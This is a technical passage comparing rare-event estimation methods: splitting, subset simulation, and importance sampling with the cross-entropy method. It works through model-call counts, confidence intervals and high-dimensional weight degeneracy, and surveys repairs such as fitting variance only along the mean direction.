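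In the adaptive version, every fraction except the last equals p₀ by construction, so the error comes from the levels. With N = 1,000, the first level has a standard deviation of about 0.054 around 1.282. If it lands one standard deviation too high, the true chance of passing it is 0.091, but the algorithm still multiplies by 0.1. This relative error of about 9% is the same size as the error of a fraction at a fixed level. Cérou and Guyader proved that, for large N, the adaptive version has the same variance as fixed levels in the best possible positions. The only extra work is sorting the scores.

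Adaptive levels can also introduce a small bias, depending on where each level is set. In the ideal case, if 100 samples survive and the level is the score of the lowest survivor, the estimate is about 1% too high per adaptive level. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* that using the score of the best discarded sample instead removes the bias, no matter how many samples the algorithm discards at each step. The 1% bias is small compared with the random error, which is 23% for the half-space with N = 1,000.

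### Replacing one sample at a time

If more samples survive each level, there are more levels but each adds less error. Taking this to its limit, Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011), in *Simulation and estimation of extreme quantiles and extreme probabilities*, analyzed an algorithm that discards only the lowest-scoring sample at each step and replaces it with a new one that scores higher. The survival share is 1 − 1/N. If M replacements bring the whole population into the failure region, the estimate is

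p̂ = (1 − 1/N)^M

Rescaling the scores gives the distribution of M. For any input, let T be −ln of the probability that a random input scores higher. If the score is continuous, T is exponentially distributed with mean 1 for every system, and an input fails when T reaches ln(1/p), which is 13.8 for p = 10⁻⁶. The lowest of N such values averages 1/N. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, once the lowest sample is replaced, the distances of all N samples above the old minimum are again exponential with mean 1. Each replacement therefore raises the minimum by an independent exponential amount with mean 1/N, so M, the number of replacements needed to reach ln(1/p), has a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p).

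From the Poisson distribution it follows that p̂ averages exactly p, and that

squared coefficient of variation = p^(−1/N) − 1 ≈ −ln(p)/N

For p = 10⁻⁶ this is 13.8/N, about a quarter of the 54/N obtained with a survival share of one tenth. The next table compares several survival shares on the half-space in the ideal case. Cérou and Guyader give 0.75 as a typical survival share.

| Survival share | Number of levels | Squared coefficient of variation | N for a 10% error |
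|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 54/N | 5,400 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20/N | 2,000 |
| 0.75 | about 48 | 16/N | 1,600 |
| 1 − 1/N | about 19,000 | 13.8/N | 1,400 |

Most of the gain comes from the first change, from 0.1 to 0.5. These figures are population sizes, not the total number of calls, which rises with every extra level because each level needs new samples.

The Poisson distribution also gives a confidence interval. Walter treats ln p̂ as Gaussian with variance −ln(p)/N. For N = 1,000 and p = 10⁻⁶, the standard deviation of ln p̂ is 0.12, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.79 to 1.26 times the estimate.

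### What dependent samples add

These formulas describe an ideal case that real runs only approximate. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, gives two conditions for it. The score must have a continuous distribution, which rules out scores that take only a few values and so produce ties. The user must also be able to draw independent samples above any level, which Bréhier says is rarely possible in real applications. In practice, each new sample is a copy of an existing one that the kernel has moved a limited distance.

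Cérou and Guyader showed exactly how this raises the variance. The ideal formula becomes a lower bound, and each level adds a term. This term depends on the chance that a sample's descendants end in failure, measured just after the sample moves and divided by the average chance. What matters is how widely this ratio varies between samples with different parents. If the kernel makes each sample's new position independent of its parent's, the chance is the same for every parent and the term is zero. If the kernel hardly moves the samples, copies of a few survivors dominate the population, and the estimate depends on which survivors happened to be there.

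To account for the correlation between successive states of a chain, Beck and Zuev multiply the squared coefficient of variation by 1 + γ, where γ measures that correlation. They report that γ is about 3 when the step size is well chosen. With p₀ = 0.1, each survivor starts a chain of ten states, so γ can range from 0, when the states are independent, to 9, when all ten are identical. A value of 3 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 between one state and the next, if the correlation decays geometrically. For the half-space, this factor of 4 raises the squared coefficient of variation from 54/N to 216/N, and the population needed for a 10% error from 5,400 to 21,600.

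That factor covers only dependence within a level. Errors are also correlated between levels, because each population descends from the last. If this correlation were perfect, the levels' standard deviations would add instead of their variances, and the squared error would be another K times larger. Beck and Zuev's formula covers the full range from uncorrelated to perfectly correlated levels, and they report that numerical experiments lie close to the uncorrelated case. How close a run comes to the ideal therefore depends on the kernel.

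### Subset simulation and adaptive multilevel splitting

Cérou and Guyader treat subset simulation and adaptive multilevel splitting as two names for the same method, but in practice people who use different names tend to make different choices.

Subset simulation normally keeps one sample in ten at each level. The original paper used this fraction, and Beck and Zuev describe it as nearly optimal. Proppe (2017) writes in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Simulation Methods for Structural Reliability Analysis* that it generally means fewer than ten levels. With N = 1,000, each of the 100 samples kept starts a chain with nine further states, and all ten states stay in the population. A new sample takes only one call but closely resembles its neighbors in the chain. The usual kernel is the modified Metropolis algorithm, which accepts or rejects the proposed change to each input separately, then checks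 once whether the resulting sample reaches the level.

Adaptive multilevel splitting usually keeps a larger share of the samples than subset simulation does, up to all but one. It picks the parents at random from the survivors, applies the kernel several times to each copy, and keeps only the final position. Walter uses 20 moves per new sample, which takes up to 20 times as many calls per sample as subset simulation but leaves the samples less correlated.

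The version that replaces one sample at a time is especially sensitive to shared ancestry. Proppe explains that the method's Poisson formula needs the paths of the initial samples to stay independent until they reach failure. The two precautions Proppe lists are applying the kernel many times and not starting repeatedly from the same sample or its offspring.

Replacing a single sample at a time is also slow on parallel hardware, where subset simulation can run all 100 chains of a level at once. In the ideal case, every sample reaches failure independently of the others, so Walter runs a small population on each processor and computes the estimate from the total number of moves. With 10 samples on each of 100 processors, the result is as accurate as with one population of 1,000. Walter advises against fewer than 10 samples per processor, because the kernel needs other samples above the discarded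 one as starting points.

### Sequential Monte Carlo with a hard threshold

Multilevel splitting and subset simulation are both forms of sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of samples through a series of gradually changing distributions. At each stage, it weights the samples to fit the next distribution, resamples them in proportion to their weights, and moves them with a kernel that preserves that distribution. The product of the average weights from each stage estimates the failure probability. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) describes subset simulation this way.

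In splitting, a sample has weight 1 if it passes the level and 0 if it does not. Resampling by weight copies the survivors at random, and the average weight is the fraction that passes. The product of average weights is therefore the product of fractions from the start of this section. Many general results about sequential Monte Carlo apply directly when the levels are fixed. Cérou and Guyader needed a new proof for adaptive levels because existing proofs relied on weights that change smoothly with the level, and splitting weights jump between 0 and 1.

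The threshold can also be soft. Johansen, Del Moral and Doucet estimate rare-event probabilities with a series of potentials, functions that gradually shift the distribution toward the event. A sample just short of the threshold can then be kept with a reduced weight, much as it still counts in the improved cross-entropy method.

In *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) use a smooth reward for the further reason that their method needs its gradient. Diffusion models generate data by removing noise in many small steps, and the method uses the gradient to push each step toward the rare event. A hard threshold is flat everywhere except at the jump, so it has no useful gradient. They proved that the estimate is right on average for any reward, so a poor choice affects only the variance. On a model of the climate, their method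 estimated the probability of combined heat and drought 9 to 1,413 times faster than plain Monte Carlo, for events with probabilities from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵.

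## How many model calls does each method need?

For the half-space with p = 10⁻⁶ and a target error of 10%, plain sampling needs 10⁸ calls, while importance sampling with a well-placed proposal needs about 540. Splitting needs 20,000 to 30,000 calls in the ideal case and 100,000 to 400,000 with realistic kernels. We get each count by setting the squared coefficient of variation to 0.1² = 0.01, solving for the number of samples, and adding up the calls that produce them.

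### The half-space at p = 10⁻⁶

For importance sampling, put the center of a standard Gaussian at the most probable failure point, b·u with b = 4.753, so that half the draws fail. A draw at position t along u has weight exp(−bt + b²/2). Counting draws that do not fail as zero, the average squared weight is

∫ φ(t) · exp(−bt + b²/2) dt over t ≥ b, which equals exp(b²) · Φ(−2b)

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Here exp(b²) is about 6.5 × 10⁹ and Φ(−2b) about 9.8 × 10⁻²², so their product is 6.4 × 10⁻¹². Dividing by p² gives 6.4, and (6.4 − 1)/0.01 is about 540 calls. The center used earlier, at 4.95, gives the same count, so a small misplacement along u does no harm.

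Splitting with a survival share of 0.1 needs 5,400 samples per level, so the first level takes 5,400 calls. The survivors stay in the population, so each of the five refills needs only 4,860 new samples, for a total of 5,400 + 5 × 4,860 = 29,700 calls. The version that replaces one sample at a time starts with about 1,390 samples and makes 13.8 replacements per starting sample, or 19,200 replacements, for a total of about 20,600 calls.

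These splitting counts assume that each call produces one independent sample. Bréhier points out that the ideal analysis corresponds to infinitely many kernel steps. With the 20 steps per replacement that Walter uses, the one-at-a-time version takes 1,390 + 20 × 19,200, or about 385,000 calls. Subset simulation uses only one call for each new sample, but the factor of 4 for correlated samples raises its population to 21,600 and its total to about 119,000 calls. This roughly threefold difference depends on the choice of 20 steps, which is a convention, and on the factor of 4, which requires a well-tuned step size.

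### How the counts grow as failure gets rarer

The next table repeats the arithmetic for other values of p, still with a 10% error.

| p | Plain sampling | Ideal splitting, survival share 0.1 | Ideal splitting, one at a time | One at a time, 20 kernel steps | Proposal at the most probable failure point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁵ | 7,600 | 5,500 | 97,000 | 350 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 30,000 | 21,000 | 385,000 | 540 |
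| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 66,000 | 45,000 | 865,000 | 690 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10¹⁴ | 118,000 | 80,000 | 1.5 million | 810 |

Plain sampling grows like 1/p. Splitting grows roughly like the square of ln(1/p), for two reasons that multiply. Moving one sample into the failure region takes ln(1/p) replacements on average, and the number of samples needed for a given error is also proportional to ln(1/p). For a target error δ and T kernel steps, Walter's count is therefore about

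T · (ln p)² / δ²

when the survival share p₀ is close to 1. For other shares, Walter multiplies this by (1 − p₀)²/(p₀(ln p₀)²), which is 1.53 at p₀ = 0.1, 1.04 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 0.75. Keeping half the samples is thus nearly as cheap as replacing them one at a time.

Walter finds that splitting needs fewer model calls than plain sampling only when the failure probability p is below about 10⁻³, assuming each replacement takes T = 20 steps. With T = 100, the same formula gives a break-even point near 10⁻⁴. Plain sampling also has no kernel to tune.

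The number of model calls the shifted Gaussian needs grows only like the square root of ln(1/p). When b is large, Φ(−b) is close to φ(b)/b, and the ratio exp(b²)Φ(−2b)/p² is approximately b√(π/2). Since b is roughly √(2 ln(1/p)), the ratio is about √(π ln(1/p)). It grows because most failing inputs lie within about 1/b of the boundary, while the proposal spreads its draws over a width of 1, so a smaller share of the draws lands near the boundary as b increases.

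*Beyond exponential tilting* proves the same rate for curved boundaries, if they are smooth enough and one failure point dominates. When the noise variance is scaled down by a factor ε, the coefficient of variation grows like ε^(−1/4). Because ln(1/p) is proportional to 1/ε, the number of calls grows like √ln(1/p). The paper tests this on a stochastic differential equation with 4,000 Gaussian inputs, at probabilities from 0.19 down to 5 × 10⁻²⁰³.

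A better-shaped proposal removes even this growth. Along u, the density of failing inputs falls off almost exponentially from the boundary. If the proposal for the half-space copies that shape, starting exactly at the boundary, a single draw has an error of about 8%. This has no practical use, because anyone who knows that the boundary is flat and where it lies can compute p directly. In *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*, Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026) approximate an unknown curved boundary with a quadratic. They send a share w of the draws above the quadratic and the rest below, in case the failure region extends there. When the approximation is good, the squared relative error is close to (1/w − 1)/n. A 10% error then takes 100 draws with w = 0.5 and 11 with w = 0.9, however rare the failure.

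### What the counts leave out

The 540 calls don't include finding the most probable failure point. For a half-space, one gradient of the score gives u and one or two runs give b, but in general finding the point takes an iterative search. If backpropagation supplies the gradient, which Tit and colleagues count as two calls, 50 search steps add 100 calls. If the simulator returns only a score, estimating one gradient by changing each of the 784 inputs in turn takes 785 calls, more than the whole sampling stage.

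Proposals that follow the curvature also need second derivatives. Wang, Katsevich and Tong compute these one direction at a time, using one forward solve of the model and one adjoint solve, which runs the linearized equations backward to get a gradient. For 149 directions that is about 300 solves, which they leave out of their counts because the number is small compared with the sampling. Omitting them is reasonable with the 5,000 samples they often use, but not if 100 samples are enough. They also made the search easier by fixing the distance to the failure point and then setting the threshold to match. A user normally has the threshold and must find the distance.

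The cross-entropy method replaces this search with learning rounds, which took 4,000 calls in the half-space example. The final estimate took another 540, so counting only the final sample would understate the total by a factor of about eight. The number of rounds rises slowly, from three at p = 10⁻³ to five at p = 10⁻¹², so with 1,000 draws per round the total rises from about 3,350 calls to 5,810. These totals assume that 1,000 draws are enough to fit the proposal accurately, which is realistic only when there are few inputs. Wang, Katsevich and Tong count (r + 1)N calls for r refits with N draws each. *Beyond exponential tilting* gives every method 100,000 runs and uses half of the cross-entropy method's runs for training.

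In splitting, gradients can make the kernel more efficient. Tit and colleagues use a Hamiltonian kernel, which follows the gradient through several small steps before accepting or rejecting the result. A move with five such steps takes about ten calls, so it saves calls only if it replaces more than ten ordinary moves. Their tests used half-spaces, with 200 runs per setting. At p = 10⁻⁶ the gradient-based kernels were better when calls were few, but the difference vanished as the number of calls grew. At p = 10⁻¹² they were clearly better even with larger numbers of calls.

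A count of model calls leaves out the method's own computing time, which can be most of the total when the model is fast. Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and colleagues (2023), in *Variational autoencoder with weighted samples for high-dimensional non-parametric adaptive importance sampling*, use a neural network as the proposal, and one execution of their method takes from under a minute to five minutes on an ordinary processor. In five minutes, a finite-element model that takes a minute per run could run five times, while a small network that takes a millisecond could run 300,000 times.

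Both splitting and importance sampling can need fewer calls to the true model if they use an approximation of the score that takes less compute. Cérou and colleagues run splitting on such an approximation and use the true model only to improve it and to correct the final estimate. Walter suggests using an approximation to accept or reject kernel steps when the aim is just to find some failing inputs. A fair comparison then counts calls to both models, weighted by the compute each call takes.

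### Running calls in parallel

The number of calls that must run one after another also matters when each call is slow. Suppose a call takes a minute and 2,160 processors are available. Plain sampling would take 32 days. Once the search is done, the 540 draws from the shifted Gaussian would take one minute. The cross-entropy method would take five minutes, one for each batch.

Subset simulation with 21,600 samples takes 55 minutes. The first level needs ten calls per processor. Each of the five refills adds nine more, because the states of a chain must be computed in sequence.

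Replacing one sample at a time is much slower. With Walter's minimum of ten samples per processor, the method can use only about 139 processors. Each makes 138 replacements of 20 steps, which takes 46 hours on average. By Walter's formula, the slowest processor takes about a quarter longer. More processors would reduce the error but not the waiting time.

Walter also derives the best survival share for ordinary splitting on a given machine, which is the share at which each level replaces as many samples as there are processors. With 1,000 processors, the best share for the half-space is about one half. The method then runs 2,000 samples through 20 levels, and with 20 kernel steps it takes a little over six hours.

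### Why a low reported variance proves little

An error bar computed from the same samples as the estimate can't account for anything those samples missed, as the proposal centered at 10u showed earlier. In an extreme case, a plain Monte Carlo run that produces no failures gives an estimated probability of zero with an estimated variance of zero. This happened in 16 of 20 runs on a problem with p = 4.79 × 10⁻⁶ in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026), even though each run used 100,000 model calls.

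Importance sampling can fail less visibly. If the half-space system also fails when u·x ≤ −4.753, p is 2 × 10⁻⁶. With the proposal still at 4.753u, the chance that a draw lands in the second region is about 10⁻²¹. A run of 540 draws therefore gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁶, half the true value, with an apparent error of 10%, and repeat runs agree. The estimator is still unbiased, because a draw in the second region would carry a weight of at least 5 × 10¹⁴. Its true variance is about 10¹⁵ times that of plain sampling with the same number of draws, but no feasible number of runs would reveal this.

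Demange-Chryst and colleagues saw a similar problem when fitting a proposal to a target with two separate peaks in ten dimensions. They specified the number of peaks in advance and fitted a Gaussian mixture using ten rounds of 10,000 draws each. The mixture covered both peaks in only 7 of 100 runs. In the other 93, it fitted one peak well and missed the other.

The usual error formula for splitting depends only on p̂ and the population size N, so a run with one kernel step per replacement gets as narrow an interval as a run with a hundred. But Tit and colleagues found that too few steps gave estimates for image classifiers far below the reference value.

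### Comparing methods fairly

A fair comparison gives each method the same total number of calls, including those for searching and learning. If the totals differ, one can compare each method with plain sampling. Demange-Chryst and colleagues calculate how many calls plain sampling would need to reach a method's coefficient of variation, and divide that by the number the method used. For the half-space at p = 10⁻⁶, this ratio is about 22,000 for the cross-entropy method, 840 for subset simulation and 260 for one-at-a-time splitting with 20 kernel steps. A ratio below 1, which they found for some mixtures, means that plain sampling would have needed fewer calls.

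The coefficient of variation should come from independent repeats of the whole procedure, since repeating only the last stage leaves out the variation from the search. If the estimates are roughly Gaussian, 20 repeats determine their spread to within about 16% and 100 repeats to within 7%. Rare bad runs are a stronger reason to use many repeats. If one run in 50 goes badly wrong, 20 repeats will include no bad runs about 67% of the time, and 100 repeats only 13% of the time. *Beyond exponential tilting* reports the median of 20 repeats for the cross-entropy method because the method occasionally produced large outliers. The median describes a typical run, but someone who can run the method only once also needs to know how bad the outliers are.

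Repeated runs show how much a method's estimates vary, but all of them can share the same error. For example, the estimates of a method that always returned zero would not vary. Gao and Karniadakis therefore report both the coefficient of variation and the distance between the average estimate and a plain Monte Carlo value. Lorek and colleagues use the difference of logarithms, which has the same size for an estimate ten times too low as for one ten times too high. This difference is infinite when the estimate is zero, so they count those failures separately.

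For plain sampling, the exact formula for the variance is safer than an observed variance. Lorek and colleagues leave out the runs without failures when they compare a method's variance with that of plain sampling. On the problem above, any run they keep has at least one failure in 100,000 calls, so its estimate of p is at least 10⁻⁵. Leaving out the other runs at least doubles the apparent variance of plain sampling and overstates the other method's advantage by the same factor. Their summary table also lists a coefficient of variation of 0.4% for plain sampling on this problem, the same as for their own best method. The formula gives 145%, so the entry must be a mistake.

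*Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025) follows most of these rules in a test of subset simulation. Each method ran 100 times with about 3,700 model calls per run. The coefficient of variation was 32.9% for subset simulation and 69.1% for plain sampling, so plain sampling would need about 4.4 times as many calls to match subset simulation. The ideal formula predicts a coefficient of variation of 17% for subset simulation with these settings. The square of the observed value is 3.9 times the square of the ideal value, close to the factor of 4 used above for correlated samples.

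The 100 subset simulation estimates averaged 4.89 × 10⁻⁴, against 4.80 × 10⁻⁴ from a separate plain Monte Carlo run of 100,000 calls. This agreement is reassuring, but the test could have missed a bias of 10%. The reference run produced only 48 failures, which gives it an error of 14%, while the average of the 100 estimates has a random error of about 3%.

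## Why does importance sampling degrade as dimension grows, and can it be repaired?

Importance sampling degrades in high dimension for two reasons. First, small mismatches between the proposal and the true distribution multiply across inputs, until a handful of draws carry almost all the weight. Second, a method that learns its proposal has to estimate more parameters as the dimension d grows, and uneven weights make its samples less informative. The half-space proposal used so far avoids both problems because it only moves the center of a standard Gaussian to a known point, so it needs about 540 draws whatever the dimension. Most repairs are designed to stay close to this case by changing the original distribution only in directions that affect failure.

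### How the weights collapse

Suppose the proposal has the right mean but a variance of v instead of 1 in every coordinate. The weight of a draw is then a product of d independent factors, so the mean squared weight is a product too. One coordinate contributes

∫ f(x)²/g(x) dx = v/√(2v − 1)

if v is above ½, and infinity otherwise. With v = 1.1 the result is 1.1/√1.2, or 1.0042, so an error of 10% in one variance hardly matters. With the same error in all d coordinates, the mean squared weight is this number to the power d. It would be 1 for a proposal equal to the true distribution.

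| Inputs | Example | Mean squared weight, v = 1.1 | Mean squared weight, v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 28 × 28 gray image | 26 | 130 |
| 3,072 | 32 × 32 color image | 3.4 × 10⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁸ |
| 150,528 | 224 × 224 color image | e⁶²⁵ | e⁹³⁵ |

These factors multiply the number of draws that an otherwise good proposal needs. If the half-space proposal has a variance of 1.1 in the 783 directions other than u, a 10% error takes about 16,000 draws instead of 540. With 3,072 inputs, it takes 220 million, more than the 100 million that plain sampling needs.

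This happens because each distribution's samples concentrate in a thin shell. True samples lie about √d from the origin, with a standard deviation of 0.71, while draws with variance 1.1 lie about 1.049√d from it. At d = 784 the two shells are 1.4 apart, or 1.9 standard deviations, and still overlap. They are 3.8 standard deviations apart at d = 3,072 and 27 apart at d = 150,528. The proposal then almost never produces a plausible sample from the true distribution.

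If every variance is off by a small relative error ε, the mean squared weight in d dimensions is about e^(dε²/2). To keep it below 2, ε must be less than about 1.2/√d, which is 4% for 784 inputs, 2% for 3,072 and 0.3% for 150,528.

The degradation is milder when measured by relative entropy instead of variance, but it still grows exponentially with dimension. A variance of 1.1 adds 0.0022 per coordinate to D, so the number of draws at which estimates become usable rises by a factor of 5.6 at d = 784, 860 at d = 3,072 and e³³¹ at d = 150,528. In the half-space with 3,072 inputs, estimates would start to be usable at around 4,000 draws instead of 5. That might be feasible, but an increase by a factor of e³³¹ is not.

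### Which changes are safe

Moving the center of a standard Gaussian by a vector m gives a mean squared weight of e^(|m|²), which depends on the length of m but not on the number of coordinates. The most probable failure point of the half-space is 4.753 from the origin at every d, so moving the center there always gives the same mean squared weight. Similarly, changing the variance in one or two directions multiplies the mean squared weight by one or two factors, however many inputs there are.

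A Gaussian centered on a most probable failure point therefore remains usable in high dimension as long as its covariance matrix stays close to the identity. If the failure region has several such points and the proposal puts a Gaussian on each, every Gaussian's covariance matrix must stay close to the identity.

Another recipe, centering a Gaussian on each of several failing inputs found in a preliminary run, generally fails. In the half-space example, a failing input is ordinary noise in every direction except u. Moving the center there shifts it by that noise too, which multiplies the mean squared weight by about e⁷⁸³. Draws from such a Gaussian land about 40 from the origin, far outside the shell. Narrower Gaussians would bring the draws closer but would have the wrong variance in every coordinate.

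### Errors in the fitted mean

The cross-entropy method estimates the center from samples, so the estimate has noise in every direction. If the first round draws 1,000 inputs and keeps the top 10%, the new center is the average of 100 inputs. In each of the 783 directions other than u, this average has a random error with variance 1/100. The squared errors add up to about 7.8, so the center is off by about 2.8 in a direction unrelated to failure. This error alone multiplies the next round's mean squared weight by e^7.8, or about 2,500.

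So 1,000 draws per round, on which the earlier total of 4,540 calls was based, is far too few for an image with 784 pixels. With 10,000 draws, the first round's error accounts for a factor of only 2.2, although later rounds add more error. In general, the squared error of the center is about d divided by the number of draws that effectively determine the center, so that number has to grow at least in proportion to d.

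### Why a full covariance matrix is harder to fit

A Gaussian with a free mean and a free covariance matrix has d(d + 3)/2 parameters, which is 495 for 30 inputs and 308,504 for 784. El Masri, Morio and Simatos (2020), in *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation*, tested how this growth affects the cross-entropy method on a half-space with p = 1.35 × 10⁻³ at every d. The standard method had large errors from about 15 inputs upward, and the improved version with the smooth threshold from about 25. At d = 30, with over 8,000 calls per run, the average estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ for the standard method and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the improved version.

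They then replaced parts of the fit with exact values to find which part caused the failure. Sampling from the best Gaussian worked well, so the Gaussian family was adequate. Fitting the mean while using the exact covariance also worked, as did fitting the mean and only the diagonal of the covariance matrix. But the method broke down when it used the exact mean and fitted the whole covariance matrix. Fitting only part of the matrix delayed the breakdown.

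When the fit fails, the estimated covariance matrix shrinks toward zero. At d = 30, the first round estimated 495 numbers from only 100 inputs above the threshold, so in some directions those inputs looked much less spread out than they should. The next proposal is too narrow in those directions, which makes its weights more uneven and leaves fewer effective samples for the following fit.

Changing the settings did not fix the standard methods. El Masri and colleagues tried averaging each new fit with the previous one, which sometimes made the algorithm converge within ten rounds. But it then often returned a probability below 10⁻¹⁰ when the true value was about 10⁻³, so convergence is not a reliable sign that the estimate is accurate.

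### The sample size for a usable covariance matrix

With unweighted samples, a number of draws proportional to the dimension d is usually enough to estimate a covariance matrix. Beh and colleagues proved that weighted samples can require many more. They consider a proposal that has variance 1 in all but a few directions and whose smallest variance, λ, is below 1.

The main mechanism takes only a few steps. The estimated covariance matrix is an average over n draws. A failing draw x whose weight is ℓ times p contributes a matrix of size

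ℓ · |x − μ|²/n

where μ is the mean of the failing inputs. In high dimension |x − μ|² is close to d, so the contribution is about ℓd/n. The matrix we want to estimate has a size of about 1. A single draw with ℓ well above n/d is therefore enough to ruin the estimate, however good the other draws are. Beh and colleagues proved that this is in fact what decides the matter. As d grows, the relative error goes to zero if (d/n) times the largest ℓ goes to zero, and it grows without limit if that product does.

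The next step is to find how large the largest weight gets. Along a direction in which the proposal has variance λ, we can write a draw as √λ · z, with z a standard Gaussian. Its weight is then proportional to exp(z²(1 − λ)/2). Among n draws the largest z² is around 2 ln n, so the largest weight is around n^(1−λ). Multiplying by d/n gives d · n^(−λ), which is small only if

n is much larger than d^(1/λ)

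The required sample size grows like d² for λ = ½ and like d⁴ for λ = ¼. The theorem omits the constants needed to calculate sample sizes, but going from 100 inputs to 784 multiplies d by 7.84, d² by 61 and d⁴ by almost 3,800.

Under the assumptions of Beh and colleagues, a number of draws that grows somewhat faster than d^(1/λ) is always enough. This growth is also necessary if the narrow directions have no influence on failure, as happens when a noisy fit narrows the proposal in the wrong place. Narrowing it in the right place can be unsafe too, since for a half-space, a proposal at the origin that is narrow exactly along u still needs about d^(1/λ) draws. For other regions the exponent can be anywhere between 1 and 1/λ, though the example that proves this is a region whose probability tends to 1, and Beh and colleagues call it very artificial.

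This is a problem for the cross-entropy method because its target Gaussian is narrow. Failing inputs in the half-space example have a variance of 0.036 along u, and Beh and colleagues mention a best-fitting Gaussian whose smallest variance is about 0.0075. The closer the method gets to its target in an early round, the more draws it may need to fit the next covariance matrix.

The proof assumes that failure depends on a bounded number of directions and that p stays above some fixed positive value as d grows. The second assumption matters most for rare failures. A fixed p of 10⁻⁶ satisfies it, but the hidden constants depend on 1/p, so the theorem does not show how large d has to be before its rates apply. If p shrinks as d grows, Beh and colleagues say the behavior is essentially unknown and could be very different. The theorem explains one way the method breaks down, but we need tests to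 see how large the effect is at realistic p.

### Tests with 100 and 334 inputs

Beh and colleagues ran three versions of the cross-entropy method on three problems, 200 times each. The first version fitted the full covariance matrix. The second fitted the variance only in the direction where the estimated variance was smallest, and the third only in the direction of the fitted mean. Both left the variance at 1 in all other directions. They repeated everything with the smooth threshold.

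| Problem | Inputs | p | Learning draws per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 100 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 |
| Quadratic boundary | 334 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 5,000 |
| Financial model | 334 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 5,000 |

With the hard threshold, the full-covariance version did not converge on either problem with 334 inputs, and did very badly on the half-space. The smallest-variance version also did very badly, with errors near 100% where it converged. Projection on the mean direction gave satisfactory results on the half-space and the financial model. On the quadratic problem it was much better than the alternatives, but its results were still not satisfactory.

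The choice of direction matters so much because noise affects the two rules differently. The smallest variance in a noisy matrix is often small by chance, and a rule that selects the smallest variance will pick it anyway. The mean is safer because, if failure depends on only a few directions, the failing inputs average zero in every other direction, so their exact mean lies in the span of those few.

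In all these tests, the best version was the one whose proposal had the largest minimum variance. This held even in the exceptional case, the half-space with the smooth threshold, where the smallest-variance rule did slightly better than the mean rule and its proposals also ended up less narrow. These results are good evidence that narrow proposals are part of the problem, but weaker evidence for the exact exponent 1/λ, because the tests did not increase d step by step to measure an exponent.

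### Fitting a single variance

El Masri and colleagues had proposed the projection on the mean. Each round estimates the mean m as usual, computes the weighted variance v of the samples along m, and sets the new covariance matrix to

I + (v − 1) · m mᵀ/|m|²

This has variance v in the direction of the mean and 1 in every other direction. The number of parameters falls from d(d + 3)/2 to d + 1, or from 308,504 to 785 for an MNIST image. The method needs no gradients or extra calls.

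The method assumes one main failure region. Most failing inputs then lie within about 1/b of a boundary at distance b, so their variance perpendicular to the boundary is only about 1/b², and the variance does change in the direction of the mean. With failure regions on opposite sides of the origin, the mean can be zero and give no direction. Even with one region, the mean may not point where the variance changes most. El Masri and colleagues include a parabolic example of this, in which their method still did better than fitting the full covariance matrix.

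On the half-space with p = 1.35 × 10⁻³, they gave each method about 8,000 calls per run and ran it 100 times. The coefficients of variation were:

| Method | d = 30 | d = 100 | d = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 100% | no convergence | no convergence |
| Full covariance, smooth threshold | 99% | no convergence | no convergence |
| Diagonal only | 5.8% | 7.4% | 27.6% |
| Diagonal only, smooth threshold | 5.1% | 6.8% | 11.2% |
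| Mean direction only | 4.6% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Mean direction only, smooth threshold | 2.6% | 4.6% | 7.3% |

Plain sampling with 8,000 calls would have an error of 30% here, so at d = 300 the diagonal version with a hard threshold offers little advantage over it. Projection on the mean with the smooth threshold is as accurate as plain sampling with about 17 times as many samples. That gain is useful, but the failure in this test isn't very rare.

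The error of the hard-threshold projection method nearly triples from 100 to 300 inputs, even though it fits one variance in both cases. The mean is the likely cause because it still has one noisy coordinate for every input. Projection removes the quadratic growth in the number of parameters but not the linear growth.

### Finding the important directions from gradients

A method that knew which directions mattered could also stop fitting the mean in the others. Uribe and colleagues find these directions from gradients of the score. They use the smooth threshold Φ(s(x)/τ), since the sharp one has no useful gradient. Their method computes the gradient of its logarithm at the samples, and averages the products of these gradients with themselves into a d × d matrix:

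H = average of ∇ln Φ(s(x)/τ) · ∇ln Φ(s(x)/τ)ᵀ over failing inputs

In practice this is a weighted average, because the samples come from the current proposal. Moving an input along the eigenvectors of H with large eigenvalues changes its nearness to failure the most. The method keeps the first r of these eigenvectors, fits a Gaussian in those r dimensions, and leaves the true distribution unchanged in the other d − r, so the weights depend only on the r chosen directions.

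For the half-space, every gradient points along u, so H has a single nonzero eigenvalue and r = 1. The method then has to fit only one mean and one variance, and the random errors in the other 783 directions disappear.

The choice of r comes with a guarantee. Let λ₁, λ₂, … now be the eigenvalues of H in decreasing order. The relative entropy from the ideal proposal to its best approximation in r directions is at most

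½ (λ_(r+1) + … + λ_d)

The user sets a tolerance and the method takes the smallest r that meets it. Since the number of draws needed is roughly e^D, a tolerance of 0.1 adds only about 10% to that number. The guarantee holds for the exact H, but the method must estimate H from weighted samples that may have missed part of the failure region. The guarantee also covers only the choice of directions, so a single Gaussian may still fit badly within them.

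Uribe and colleagues developed the method because the cross-entropy method's existing proposal families for high dimension worked only up to the order of 100 inputs. They tested it on two algebraic problems and on a structure whose stiffness varies randomly from place to place. The response of such a structure often smooths out local variations, so it depends mostly on a few broad patterns of stiffness, and a small r can be enough. If the eigenvalues of H decline slowly, r has to be large and the method helps little.

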